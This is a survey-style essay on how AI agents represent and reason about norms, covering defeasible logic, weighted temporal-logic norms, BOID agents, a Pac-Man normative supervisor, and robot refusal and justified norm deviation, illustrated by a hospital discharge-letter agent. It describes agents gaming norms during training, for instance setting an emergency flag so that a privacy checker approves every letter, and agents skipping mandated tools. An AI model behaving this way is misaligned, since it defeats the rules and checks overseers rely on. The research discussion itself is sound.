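Suppose next that the agent sends the full letter by mistake, without her consent. The hospital has two more rules for this:

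- Reporting rule: if health data has left the team without consent, the agent must report this to the privacy officer.
- False-alarm rule: if no health data has left the team without consent, the agent must not file such a report.

Like the promise and the apology, these rules require opposite things depending on whether somebody has broken a duty. The contradiction arose in standard deontic logic because the system reasoned from what *ought* to have happened, so the duty to keep the promise implied a duty not to apologise. The ward's rules apply only to what *has* happened. Once the disclosure is among the facts, the reporting rule applies and the false-alarm rule does not, so the agent concludes that it must report. The letter still counts as a breach of the privacy rule. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* also arranges norms in chains of preferences, and a chain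 such as "do not disclose, and failing that, report" would suit this case.

All this depends on somebody having ranked the rules. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, defeasible logic normally draws neither conclusion. That is far better than concluding that everything is obligatory, but it leaves the agent without an answer. The hospital could also accidentally rank its rules in a circle, because the definition doesn't restrict the priority order.

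A general principle can reduce the need to rank norms individually. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), a more specific obligation overrides a more general one that conflicts with it, though an unresolved conflict still makes every sentence derivable. Preferring the specific rule works well for exceptions written into a single set of rules, but badly when the norms come from different sources. For example, a ward custom of telling the children of diabetic patients about insulin is more specific than data protection law, but it doesn't override the law.

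### Weighing norms when the outcome is uncertain

The rules above treat every fact as certain, but an agent often has only probabilities. The patient may have agreed that her daughter can know everything, but if the address on file is six years old, the letter might reach a stranger. Strict priorities don't determine how likely that has to be before the agent should wait.

Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their method for such settings. They want norms that apply only in the right context, that an agent can cite when people ask for reasons, and that it could learn from an instruction. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which describes how things unfold over time. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("at some point"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). "Never leak data" becomes G ¬leaked, and "tell the family at some point" becomes F told. The usual definition of U requires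 the condition after it to come true eventually. If "share nothing until she consents" is written as ¬shared U consented, an agent would therefore breach the norm if the patient never consented, even if it had shared nothing.

The environment is a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is the temporal formula and w is a positive number for its importance. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. A small automaton built from the formula keeps track of whether the norm is still on course. While the norm is suspended, the automaton stays where it is, as if that step had not happened, and the agent pays the weight w. The total cost of a course of events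 is

violation cost = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + γ³W₃ + …

where Wₜ is the sum of the weights of all norms suspended at step t. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later violations count for less and keeps the total finite. The program then looks for the policy (a plan that fixes what to do in each situation) with the lowest expected violation cost. Roughly speaking, the agent obeys as many important norms as it can for as long as it can.

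Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), don't injure people or let them be injured (40,000), and don't talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor is 0.99.

A robot with only the cleaning norm cannot obey it perfectly, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot occasionally suspends the norm to recharge so that it doesn't have to abandon it for good. In another scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if there is a mess there.

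Broken glass makes the decision harder. At each step, there is a 0.125 probability that the person enters the room and gets hurt, so leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty for that is only 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and there is an 80% chance the call is still going on, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot risks interrupting the call and never cleans up the glass.

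That last result depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass forever would cost 200, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. This small change in γ reverses the decision, though few people would think of γ as a moral judgement. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but the alternatives they consider also have problems. For example, if the agent minimises its average cost over an endless future, a temporary violation doesn't matter.

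On the ward, the agent could at least use this method to decide whether to post the letter to the old address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leak to a stranger has a weight of 1,000 and a delay until the morning has a weight of 30. If there is a 5% chance that the daughter has moved, posting the letter has an expected harm of 50, so the agent waits until somebody has checked the address. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is 20, and the agent posts the letter. That seems sensible, but the hospital would have to justify treating one leaked diagnosis as being as bad as about 33 late letters.

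The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms. Since each norm can be kept or suspended, ten norms give 1,024 combinations at every step, and twenty give over a million. The agent must also know the norms, their weights and all the probabilities in advance. In the four scenarios, the program did what its designers intended in a very small world, but no people took part, so it is still unknown whether people would agree with its choices.

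### Asking people to settle the conflict beforehand

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) leave the moral choice to people. Their example is a care robot whose user refuses to take medication. Respect for the user's autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and the duty to prevent harm may be a reason not to. Doctors, nurses, carers and patients decide in advance when each consideration should take priority, and the robot carries out their decision.

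To find out where people need to come in, Townsend and colleagues use a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists developed to show how people make decisions at work. The left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker compares options with goals, and the right side goes down through tasks and procedures to the action. The lower steps need only skills and stored rules. A timer reminds the robot about the medication, for instance, and the robot registers the refusal and checks what kind of medication it is. At the top of the ladder someone has to choose between autonomy and preventing harm, and Townsend and colleagues give that step to people, because they hold that current agents cannot take in the wider context or predict consequences well enough. (This looks dated as a general claim about AI, since agents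 built on language models do compare options and predict consequences, though it doesn't follow that they should set the priorities.)

People then write rules of the form "when A then B unless C", in which the "unless" part is the defeater. There are four rules in the example:

- If the medication is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls for support immediately.
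- If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot stands off for two hours first.
- If it is not critical, such as a vitamin tablet, the robot doesn't administer it and counts the refusal.
- After ten refusals of non-critical medication, the robot calls for support and resets the counter.

Townsend and colleagues translate these into a formal language for such rules, but the translation introduces two errors. In the English version, the robot waits two hours if the urgency is moderate or low. In the formal version, it waits only if the urgency is *below* medium, so if a user refused a medium-urgency antibiotic, the robot would administer it within a minute. The English version also has the robot stand off *for* two hours, while the formal rule requires it to act *within* two hours, so it could act after five minutes. These errors are small, but they occurred in a worked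 example with only four rules and one robot. A hospital would have hundreds of rules, and the people who understand the ethics would often be unable to read the code.

The rules are also open to question. In many countries, an adult who understands the consequences may refuse even life-saving treatment, so it could be assault for a robot to give such a person insulin against their will. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choices in the example are correct. They suggest that rule writers imagine not knowing which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might turn out to be the patient would perhaps write the first rule differently.

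The method is less interactive than its title suggests. While the robot is at work, the user can refuse and the robot can call for support, but neither can change which principle takes priority. People are meant to be consulted beforehand, but Townsend and colleagues leave gathering their views to future work. They also admit that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and that priorities depend on context. For example, preventing harm sounds more important than respecting autonomy, but not when the harm is trivial and the interference is serious.

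### Priorities, weights and people's time

All of these methods rely on human judgement and differ mainly in the form people must supply it in. Defeasible logic requires a ranking, which people can discuss in ordinary language. For example, a lawyer can explain why consent overrides the rule on health data, and a patient can object. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires numbers, which are harder to justify but allow the agent to take probabilities into account. Townsend and colleagues' method requires meetings, which produce rankings and exceptions much like those of defeasible logic, so it is mostly a way to obtain the input.

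Numerical weights face a philosophical objection. Townsend and colleagues cite Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that the moral status of an act is not generally the sum of separate contributions from each relevant factor. For example, when the patient agrees that her daughter may know, the letter no longer wrongs her, which is different from adding points in its favour to set against the points for privacy. A temporal formula can express this by prohibiting disclosure only until consent, if its author thinks of it, but adding up weights cannot reveal it.

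Strict rankings of norms can make an agent too cautious when outcomes are uncertain. If privacy always comes before telling the family, and every letter has a tiny chance of reaching the wrong person, the agent should never send a letter that contains health data. A hospital would not accept this, so it would have to set a level of risk that the agent may ignore, and this threshold would work much like a weight.

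For the ward it seems best to combine the methods. Kasenberg and Scheutz's theory does so by ranking norms in levels and using weights only to choose between norms on the same level, although their program uses weights alone. The hospital could rank consent and the doctor's approval of medication above everything else, with a stated threshold for negligible risks. It could use weights for lesser matters such as punctuality and cost, where a poor choice does little harm and people are used to making trade-offs.

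When the ranking doesn't cover a conflict, the agent should refer it to a person. This takes time the nurse was already short of, so it works only if such conflicts are rare. If the agent calls the night nurse about the same kind of letter three times in a week, the hospital should add the missing rule.

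## How norms enter the agent's choice of action

Adding a rule to the hospital's list changes what the agent does only if some part of the program checks the rule when the agent chooses its next action. Designers have tried putting this check in several parts of the program, and its location matters most when every available action breaks some rule.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many agents in the multi-agent tradition follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe beliefs as the agent's information about the world, desires as its goals, and intentions as the desires it has committed to pursuing. A program stores all three as data with rules for updating them, so the names don't imply that the agent has an inner life.

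Suppose the discharge agent's goal is to tell the family. Its library has one plan for a letter and another for a phone call, and each plan lists the conditions for using it. The agent has no phone number, so it discards the phone plan, adopts the letter plan and carries out the steps. If a step fails, it looks for another plan that fits the goal.

Intentions keep the agent from reopening every decision whenever something changes. Explicit goals also help it recognise when to give up. In Dignum and Dignum's example, an agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris searches only routes that lie roughly in the right direction and stops when it has tried them all, so it never books a flight via Rome.

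Plain BDI does not represent norms separately. A designer can build the privacy rule into the letter plan by leaving out health data, but then the agent has no record of the rule, and a plan added later may break it. Treating privacy as a desire makes it compete with the agent's other desires. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) therefore proposes representing obligations and norms explicitly and keeping them separate from desires and goals.

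### Obligations as a fourth component

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each of the four components is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts from what it observes and applies its belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next component and returns to the belief rules, repeating this until it reaches no new conclusions. No rule may contradict a conclusion the agent has already reached, so components earlier in the order win conflicts with later ones.

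Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six orders that begin with beliefs, because an agent that put desires before beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. For example, it would conclude that it was going on a long holiday even though it believed it could not get time off. They call an agent social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if its desires come first. An agent whose intentions come before both is called stable or "simple-minded".

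Their main example concerns a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, its secretary has already booked an expensive flight, it is under an obligation not to spend too much, and it would like a good hotel. Two agents that differ only in the order of the last two components choose different hotels:

- BIOD (beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires): the agent adopts the obligation to limit spending. Its beliefs tell it that after an expensive flight this means a cheap hotel. The desire for a good hotel now contradicts an earlier conclusion, so the agent drops it.
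- BIDO (beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations): the agent adopts the desire for a good hotel before it considers the obligation, and books the good hotel.

An order of priority settles only the conflicts that an agent's beliefs allow it to detect. Broersen and colleagues' printed result for the selfish agent omits the spending limit, but under their own definition it should still be there. The agent has no rule from which to conclude that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much, so nothing blocks the obligation to keep to the limit when its turn comes. The agent therefore ends up with two aims that it cannot both achieve.

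Beliefs also determine which obligations apply. If the discharge agent wrongly believes that the patient has consented, even a perfectly social agent will send the letter. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including norms whose conditions refer to what agents believe.

How an agent ranks intentions against obligations also matters on the ward. Suppose the patient consents to the full letter at eight o'clock, and the agent forms the intention to send it at ten. At nine, she withdraws her consent. In a BIOD agent, the earlier intention overrides the new obligation, so the agent sends the letter unless something makes it reconsider. A BOID agent withholds it. Both count as social in this classification, but a hospital could use only the BOID agent. However, a BOID agent may drop a half-finished plan whenever a new obligation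 arrives, even a minor one.

A weakness of ranking whole components is that, in a social agent, even the most trivial house rule overrides the strongest desire, including one the agent has on the patient's behalf.

Broersen and colleagues also show why an agent should work out all the consequences of a choice before making it. Suppose Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and cannot do both. Another norm requires him to tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. The task is trivial, but Al will look unreliable if he says nothing. An agent that compared only the two tasks would overlook the duty to tell Bob, which arises only once the agent has decided not to do Bob's task. The full version of BOID therefore constructs several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list ways of selecting, starting with random choice, and concede that all of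 them have drawbacks.

They wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog and tried it on their own examples, but ran no measured experiment. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) later revised the architecture to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks goals for the future.

### Filter, cost and checker

BOID determines the agent's goals. The agent must still choose among plans, and there are three common ways to make norms affect that choice.

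A filter removes every plan that breaks a norm, and the agent chooses the most useful remaining plan. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies this idea to whole policies, to find the one with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms.

The cost design keeps every plan and subtracts a penalty for each violation. The agent chooses the plan p with the highest value of

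U(p) − (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …)

where U(p) is the plan's usefulness, wᵢ is the penalty for breaking norm i, and vᵢ is 1 if the plan breaks it and 0 if not. *Mechanical Conscience*, a preprint from May 2026, replaces such yes-or-no verdicts with a real-valued degree of compliance, so that an agent can be a little or a long way off a norm.

With a checker, the agent proposes an action, and a separate reasoner examines it before the agent carries it out. The reasoner can identify the rule that the action would break, so that the agent can correct its proposal.

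The table below compares three plans for the ward, using invented numbers. The patient has not said whether her family may have her health data.

| Plan | Usefulness | Norm broken | Penalty | Usefulness minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full letter tonight | 100 | Privacy | 30 | 70 |
| Send a short letter tonight, without health data | 60 | None | 0 | 60 |
| Ask the patient in the morning, then send the full letter | 50 | Telling the family in time | 20 | 30 |

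The filter leaves only the short letter, so the agent sends it. If the agent instead subtracts a penalty for the privacy breach, it sends the full letter, which discloses the diagnosis, because that letter scores 70 after the penalty and the short letter scores 60. Raising the penalty above 40 would prevent this, but a more useful letter could still outweigh it.

The filter can leave the agent with no plan to act on. If nobody has written a plan for a short letter, both remaining plans break a norm and the filter removes them. The penalty-based design still selects a plan, but it makes the bad choice of the full letter as long as the privacy penalty is below 70.

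A checker suits agents that write text, since nobody can list every possible letter in advance. The agent drafts the full letter, the checker flags the sentence about insulin, and the agent deletes it. The agent can therefore arrive at the short letter even if no plan for it existed. But the checker evaluates a proposal only once the agent makes it, and by then no good alternative may remain.

Designers can combine these methods. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an architecture in which norms limit what the planner may consider, and a value system weighs gains, costs and risks. In Sifakis's example, a self-driving car rules out running a red light altogether, but he also describes breaking a norm as a trade-off between better performance and a sanction. A norm cannot be both a strict limit and a trade-off in the same decision, because the agent never weighs a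 plan that the norm has already ruled out.

### A logic engine supervises Pac-Man

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter driven by a logic engine and measured its effect on an agent that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with points as the reward. Pac-Man moves through a maze, earning 10 points for each food pellet and losing one point per time step. He earns 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 if he collides with a ghost, which ends the game. After he eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues added a "vegan" norm that forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts.

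The trained player estimates the total reward it can expect from each possible move onward and picks the move with the highest estimate. Just before that choice, the supervisor receives the state of the game and the list of possible moves, translates them into defeasible logic, and passes them to a theorem prover, which works out what the norms forbid. The supervisor then deletes the forbidden moves, and the player picks the best remaining one.

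Translating the norm into the player's actions is the laborious part, because the norm is about eating ghosts, while the player can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add rules for when a move counts as eating a ghost. If a scared ghost is on or next to the square to the north, moving north counts as eating it, so the ban on eating becomes a ban on moving north. They made these rules cautious because the player cannot know whether the ghost will move away.

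When every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows the moves with the highest score. This counts all norms as equal, so on the ward, a letter that leaked a diagnosis but was punctual and polite would score higher than one that kept it private but was late and curt.

Two trained players each played 100 test games per condition. The "safe" player had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" player had learned to eat the scared ones. In the "vegetarian" conditions, the norm protected only the blue ghost.

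| Player and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with danger zones | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

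The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hungry player ate from 1.7 per game to none. The player's average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 those ghosts had been worth, probably because it also won a few more games. So the supervisor did not hurt the player's game beyond taking away the points for eating ghosts.

The remaining violations occur when Pac-Man is caught between two ghosts or in a corner, where every move might count as eating a ghost, or when he reaches a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. In the second case, the ghost is not scared until he has eaten the pellet, so no rule applies when he chooses the move. The supervisor evaluates one move at a time and does nothing to keep him out of these situations.

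It does log each violation, and from the logs Neufeld and colleagues identified four dangerous spots in the maze. They added a norm against entering these spots, without retraining the player, and report that violations fell from one blue ghost eaten in 100 games to none. The share of games won fell from 94% to 87%. Both changes could be due to chance.

An earlier system by Noothigattu and colleagues, which built the ban into the learning, ate about as few ghosts as the supervised safe player. The case for the logic engine is therefore that people can change its rules in minutes and look up which rule blocked a move.

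### From filtering moves to training with penalties

Later work has mostly tried to handle situations where a filter acts too late. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) developed the supervisor into a more general method for adding ethical rules to behaviour that an agent has already learned. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) also used the supervisor during training, with the logic engine determining which actions are punished. In principle, a player trained this way can learn to avoid a corridor that ends in a trap. The tests used a small maze with one ghost because the simpler learning method could not handle the full game.

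*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaces the logic engine with a solver for answer-set programming, in which a problem is written as rules and a program finds the solutions. "Weak constraints" are conditions that a solution may break for a penalty, so the solver can rank bad options by more than the number of conditions they break. The paper compares this approach with the original supervisor over 1,000 games, again of Pac-Man.

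*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes an agent that learns to minimise penalties for violating norms. In the paper's case studies, this approach handled exceptions, deadlines and duties that arise from breaking other duties.

An agent penalized during training can learn to game the norms, much as other learning systems exploit flaws in their reward. A filter added after training does not create this opportunity. Benoît Alcaraz, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the behavior norm avoidance. In some of his test cases, the agent itself creates the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Suppose the ward's privacy rule had an exception for emergencies, and the discharge agent could set the emergency flag. If the agent were penalized during training for each forbidden disclosure,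 it might learn to set the flag before writing a letter. It would never break the privacy rule, and a checker that read only the letters would approve every one.

Alcaraz's method for reducing norm avoidance is part of a larger design in which several advisors supervise the learner. Each advisor represents a stakeholder and presents arguments for or against applying a norm in the present situation. A symbolic reasoner weighs the arguments, while the learner works out how to act. Another program extracts the arguments from data, since writing every reason for an exception by hand would take too long. For the ward, a simpler precaution would be to stop the agent from changing any fact that determines which norms apply to it.

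### A proposal for teams of programmers

An agent playing Pac-Man has only five moves, but one built on a language model can write any sentence or program, which makes it far more useful and much harder to supervise. One response is to put the language model inside a BDI agent. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a system called NatBDI, in which developers write plans in restricted English and a language model checks whether a plan's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. According to the survey, calling a language model at each step makes an agent slow and expensive.

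Dam, Mahala and colleagues go further by adding norms in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. They imagine a software team in 2035 with a few people and tens or hundreds of agents that write, review and test code. Each agent has beliefs, desires, intentions and a memory. Some beliefs are logical facts, such as where the code is stored, and others come from asking a language model. For instance, the plan for developing a feature applies only if a task is unfinished and the language model answers yes when asked whether it is feasible. The agent then has the model write the code, saves it and records the task as implemented.

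A component called the normative reasoner checks the agent's conduct at several stages. It first examines goals, and rejects or revises any that would, for example, store users' input in breach of a privacy rule. It then filters out plans such as one for a login system that writes secret access keys into the code. It also monitors actions while a plan is running, because a permitted plan can still go wrong. If a badly configured tool records users' internet addresses, the agent removes them from the log. The reasoner also checks the language model's output for invented content and for breaches of safety or privacy norms.

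This last check is the most important, but Dam and colleagues give no method for it. Neufeld and colleagues could connect "eating" to five moves with a few rules, but no comparable set of rules connects "privacy leak" to the lines of code that might cause one. Ordinary scanning tools can find a secret key in a program because keys have a recognisable form. Whether a line leaks personal data often depends on how other parts of the system use it. A second language model could judge that, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and its assessment would no longer be a proof.

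Commitments are meant to hold the team together. Dam and colleagues write a commitment of x to y as C(x, y, r, u), where r is the condition and u the result. When the coding agent submits new code, for example, the testing agent owes it test results:

C(TestingAgent, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Test_Results_Available)

("PR" stands for pull request, the usual way of submitting code for review.) The system derives the sequence of messages between the two agents from the commitment, so nobody has to program it separately. If the testing agent fails to meet its commitment, that triggers a new one, such as passing the job to someone else or calling in a human reviewer.

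People make commitments too, often without noticing. In another example, the team lead tells the coding agent that she will review its pull request in the next 24 hours, and the agent records C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h). Her 24 hours start when she speaks, but the recorded commitment seems to start them when the agent submits the code. If the agent submits a day later, she could be in breach of what she said before there is anything to review, or the recorded version could give her a day longer than she meant. An agent that turns casual remarks into formal duties should at least read each duty back to the person and ask whether it is right.

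So far Dam and colleagues have built only the core of the individual agent. They plan to compare it with other systems on programming tasks, implement both the norms that govern several agents together and the commitments between people and agents, and find out what professional developers think of these agents as teammates. Their statement that the framework can scale to large teams is therefore a prediction.

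### Explicit norms or learned ones

Dignum and Dignum make the general case for this sort of design. They compare ten ideas from multi-agent research with current "agentic AI", by which they mean agents built mostly on language models. They list norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled" in agentic AI. An institution here assigns roles to the participants and defines what each role may do. They argue that without one, it is difficult to ensure that agents behave consistently, share responsibility or comply with their organisation's aims. They recommend starting from a traditional agent that uses language models for particular parts of the work and checks the results.

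A language model can usually tell what a hospital expects without anybody programming those expectations, because it was trained on people's writing, which is full of rules, excuses, complaints and apologies. But Dignum and Dignum argue that the importance of norms becomes clear when people break them. For example, nobody objects if a man speeds to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. Such violations reveal the values behind a norm, but they are rare and varied, so in their view a model will hardly learn them from data. They add that the data come mainly from Western societies, whose values others do not share.

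The argument from rarity is weak because people write about norm violations far more than compliance, even though violations are rarer in daily life. For example, someone is more likely to write about speeding to the maternity ward than about driving at the speed limit. A model's training text may therefore contain more exceptions than ordinary cases. The point about Western data is stronger, since a model could apply one society's expectations to a patient from another without giving any sign of it.

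They report, as an example of a poor guardrail, that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people but told one about tall people. They take this as evidence that norms added by hand work only to a limited extent. But many people would draw the same distinction, because fat people face more contempt than tall people do, so the example doesn't show that the difference in treatment is a mistake.

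Learning does not give the hospital a rule it can read, change and enforce. A model that can correctly state that health data are confidential may still disclose them when a prompt makes disclosure seem helpful, and how often agents do this has to be measured. When data protection law changes, the hospital can edit an explicit rule the same day, but it cannot find where a trained model stores the old rule or be sure that a new instruction has replaced it everywhere.

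The two approaches can also work together, with the model suggesting norms and people approving them. In the experiments for *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model plays a newcomer among agents that know a hidden rule of conversation. It watches the agents and has to state what each one seems to believe the rule is and how strongly that agent teaches or enforces it. On a ward, a head nurse could read such a statement and correct it before the agent acted on it. She would also notice if the agent had learned a bad habit, such as discussing patients in the lift.

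Roles would remain difficult even then. Dignum and Dignum observe that a boss may ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, because looking after meetings is part of the job, but not to bring coffee to the boss's home. The same person makes both requests, and the actions are almost the same. To tell the requests apart, an agent needs to know what its role covers. It also needs to know what it may do when an instruction falls outside that role.

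## When an agent may refuse an instruction or depart from a norm

Refusing an instruction is different from breaking a norm, and an agent often refuses an instruction because of a norm. For example, a nurse might tell a hospital's discharge agent to send a patient's family the full discharge letter, although the patient has not said whether they may know her diagnosis. If the agent refuses, it disobeys the nurse but complies with the hospital's rule on health data.

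Agents can also break norms, for better or worse reasons. Suppose the patient has gone home, and her daughter rings the ward because her mother is sweating, shaking and confused. These can be signs that insulin has lowered her blood sugar too far. The privacy rule exists to protect the patient, but silence about the insulin could now harm her. If the agent tells the daughter about the insulin, it breaks the rule to protect the patient, which is the rule's purpose. If it had put the diagnosis in the original letter just to finish the task in fewer steps, it would have broken the same rule for a goal of its own.

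Breaches of a norm can look alike from the outside. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares driverless taxis that exceed a 50 km/h limit. One speeds to arrive sooner, because it is unlikely to get caught or because the time saved is worth the fine. Another speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, and would do so whether or not anybody was watching. The paper calls the first direct disobedience and the second a norm exception. It also describes civil disobedience, which is a public breach meant to change a rule, and trolling, as when a car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines. A ward does not need either of these from its agent, which can report a bad rule to the management.

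An agent can also disobey for its own ends in minor ways. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes language-model agents that are told to use a calculator tool but do simple sums directly in their text, perhaps to save time or computation. This may seem sensible if the answer is correct, but a lucky result would not excuse skipping a check for a patient's consent. Developers therefore have to mark which instructions are mandatory and which are only advisory.

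### Five checks before obeying

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a mechanism that lets a robot reject an order and explain why. They list five conditions for accepting one. The nurse's instruction to send the full letter meets four of them:

- Knowledge: does the agent know how to do it? It has a plan for writing and sending letters.
- Capacity: is it able to do it? It has the address and access to the file.
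- Priority and timing: can it do it now? It is only waiting for the transport firm to reply, so it has time.
- Social role and obligation: does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? The nurse may give it orders about letters, whereas a dispatcher at the transport firm may not.
- Normative permissibility: would obeying violate a norm? It would, because nobody has recorded the patient's consent.

The agent therefore refuses on the last ground. If the nurse had told it to double the insulin dose, it would have refused one step earlier, because only a doctor can approve that.

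Briggs and Scheutz combine the last two conditions in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot agent adopts an action as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and no permission to leave it undone. In standard deontic logic the second condition would be redundant, because an obligation already rules out that permission. Here "obligation" means only that someone's role gives them a claim on the robot. A supervisor has such a claim for ordinary tasks, and an administrator for reserved ones. A safety rule can then release the robot from the claim by permitting it to leave undone any action that might harm someone.

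However, a release is weaker than a prohibition. It allows the robot to skip the action but gives it no reason to avoid the action. For health data, the hospital would need a prohibition, because a released agent could still send the letter if it had some other reason to.

In the main demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands near an edge. It sits down and stands up on command. When a person tells it to walk forward, it declines because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, it objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot says "Okay" and walks when ordered again.

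The two refusals have different causes. The first time, the robot accepted the order and began to carry it out, but failed when its sonar detected the edge. It added the edge to its beliefs, so the second time the safety rule stopped it before it started. The program checks whether the robot knows how to act, then checks role and permissibility, and may detect a physical obstacle only when the robot tries to act. This order differs from that of the five conditions in the list. Finding obstacles by trying works for a robot that can stop at the edge, but it doesn't suit the discharge agent, which can't take back a letter it has sent.

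The person's promise to catch the robot changes the outcome because the safety rule allows exceptions, but the published rules include no test of whether the person will keep it. The discharge agent would have the same problem if the nurse responded to its refusal by saying that the patient had agreed that afternoon. It could accept her word but record the statement under her name, so that she is accountable for it.

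In other demonstrations, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle and refused orders from a speaker without the right role. Briggs and Scheutz call this work a proof of concept. They had written the explanations by hand for particular cases and had not yet tested the mechanism systematically. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that a robot's wording matters as well as its decision.

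### When departing from a norm is justified

Under the fifth check, a norm settles the matter, which is too simple for the daughter's call. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, propose norm deviation as a basis for responsible autonomy. They argue that agents should normally respect norms but deviate when blind compliance would make things worse. They also argue that the legitimacy of a breach should determine the sanction, rather than be judged by it.

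An agent may have several kinds of reason to deviate: the interests or values of the people it represents, the public interest, or protest against the norm itself. Any such reason then has to withstand three questions, which Singh and Singh adapt from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On the ward they would go roughly like this:

- Objective validity: do the facts support the claim? The symptoms and the time of the last insulin dose suggest low blood sugar.
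- Subjective validity: did the agent believe it, and act with that intention? An agent that mentioned the insulin only to end the call sooner would fail here.
- Practical validity: was the act right in its context? If the night doctor can take the call within seconds, the agent has no need to disclose anything itself.

The agent could therefore be right about the danger and still have no good reason to break the rule. It would be different if nobody answered and the ambulance was half an hour away.

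Singh and Singh draw on court cases, where lawyers have argued over real breaches with a great deal at stake. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock to save his family from a storm, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity made this lawful. Two cases on medical confidentiality are more similar to the ward. In 1996, the US Supreme Court protected a therapist's notes about a police officer who had killed someone. In 1976, the California Supreme Court allowed a murdered woman's parents to sue because her killer's psychiatrist, who knew of his plan, had warned some campus police officers but not her or her family. In the California case, confidentiality gave way because there was imminent danger to an identifiable person. The harm must also be foreseeable, since nobody can have a duty to break a norm to prevent something they could not have predicted.

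Some of their examples are less convincing. They cite the *Masterpiece Cakeshop* case as showing that a baker's religious values do not justify refusing a same-sex couple a wedding cake. But the Supreme Court ruled for the baker, on the narrow ground that the state commission had been hostile to his religion. They also consider a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. They find this unjustified if the aim is to help the client buy an expensive house, because the debt may ruin the client. They suggest it may be valid on all three counts if the aim is to offset the bank's bias against minorities. But the application is just as false in the second case, and the client could still face unaffordable payments and possibly fraud charges.

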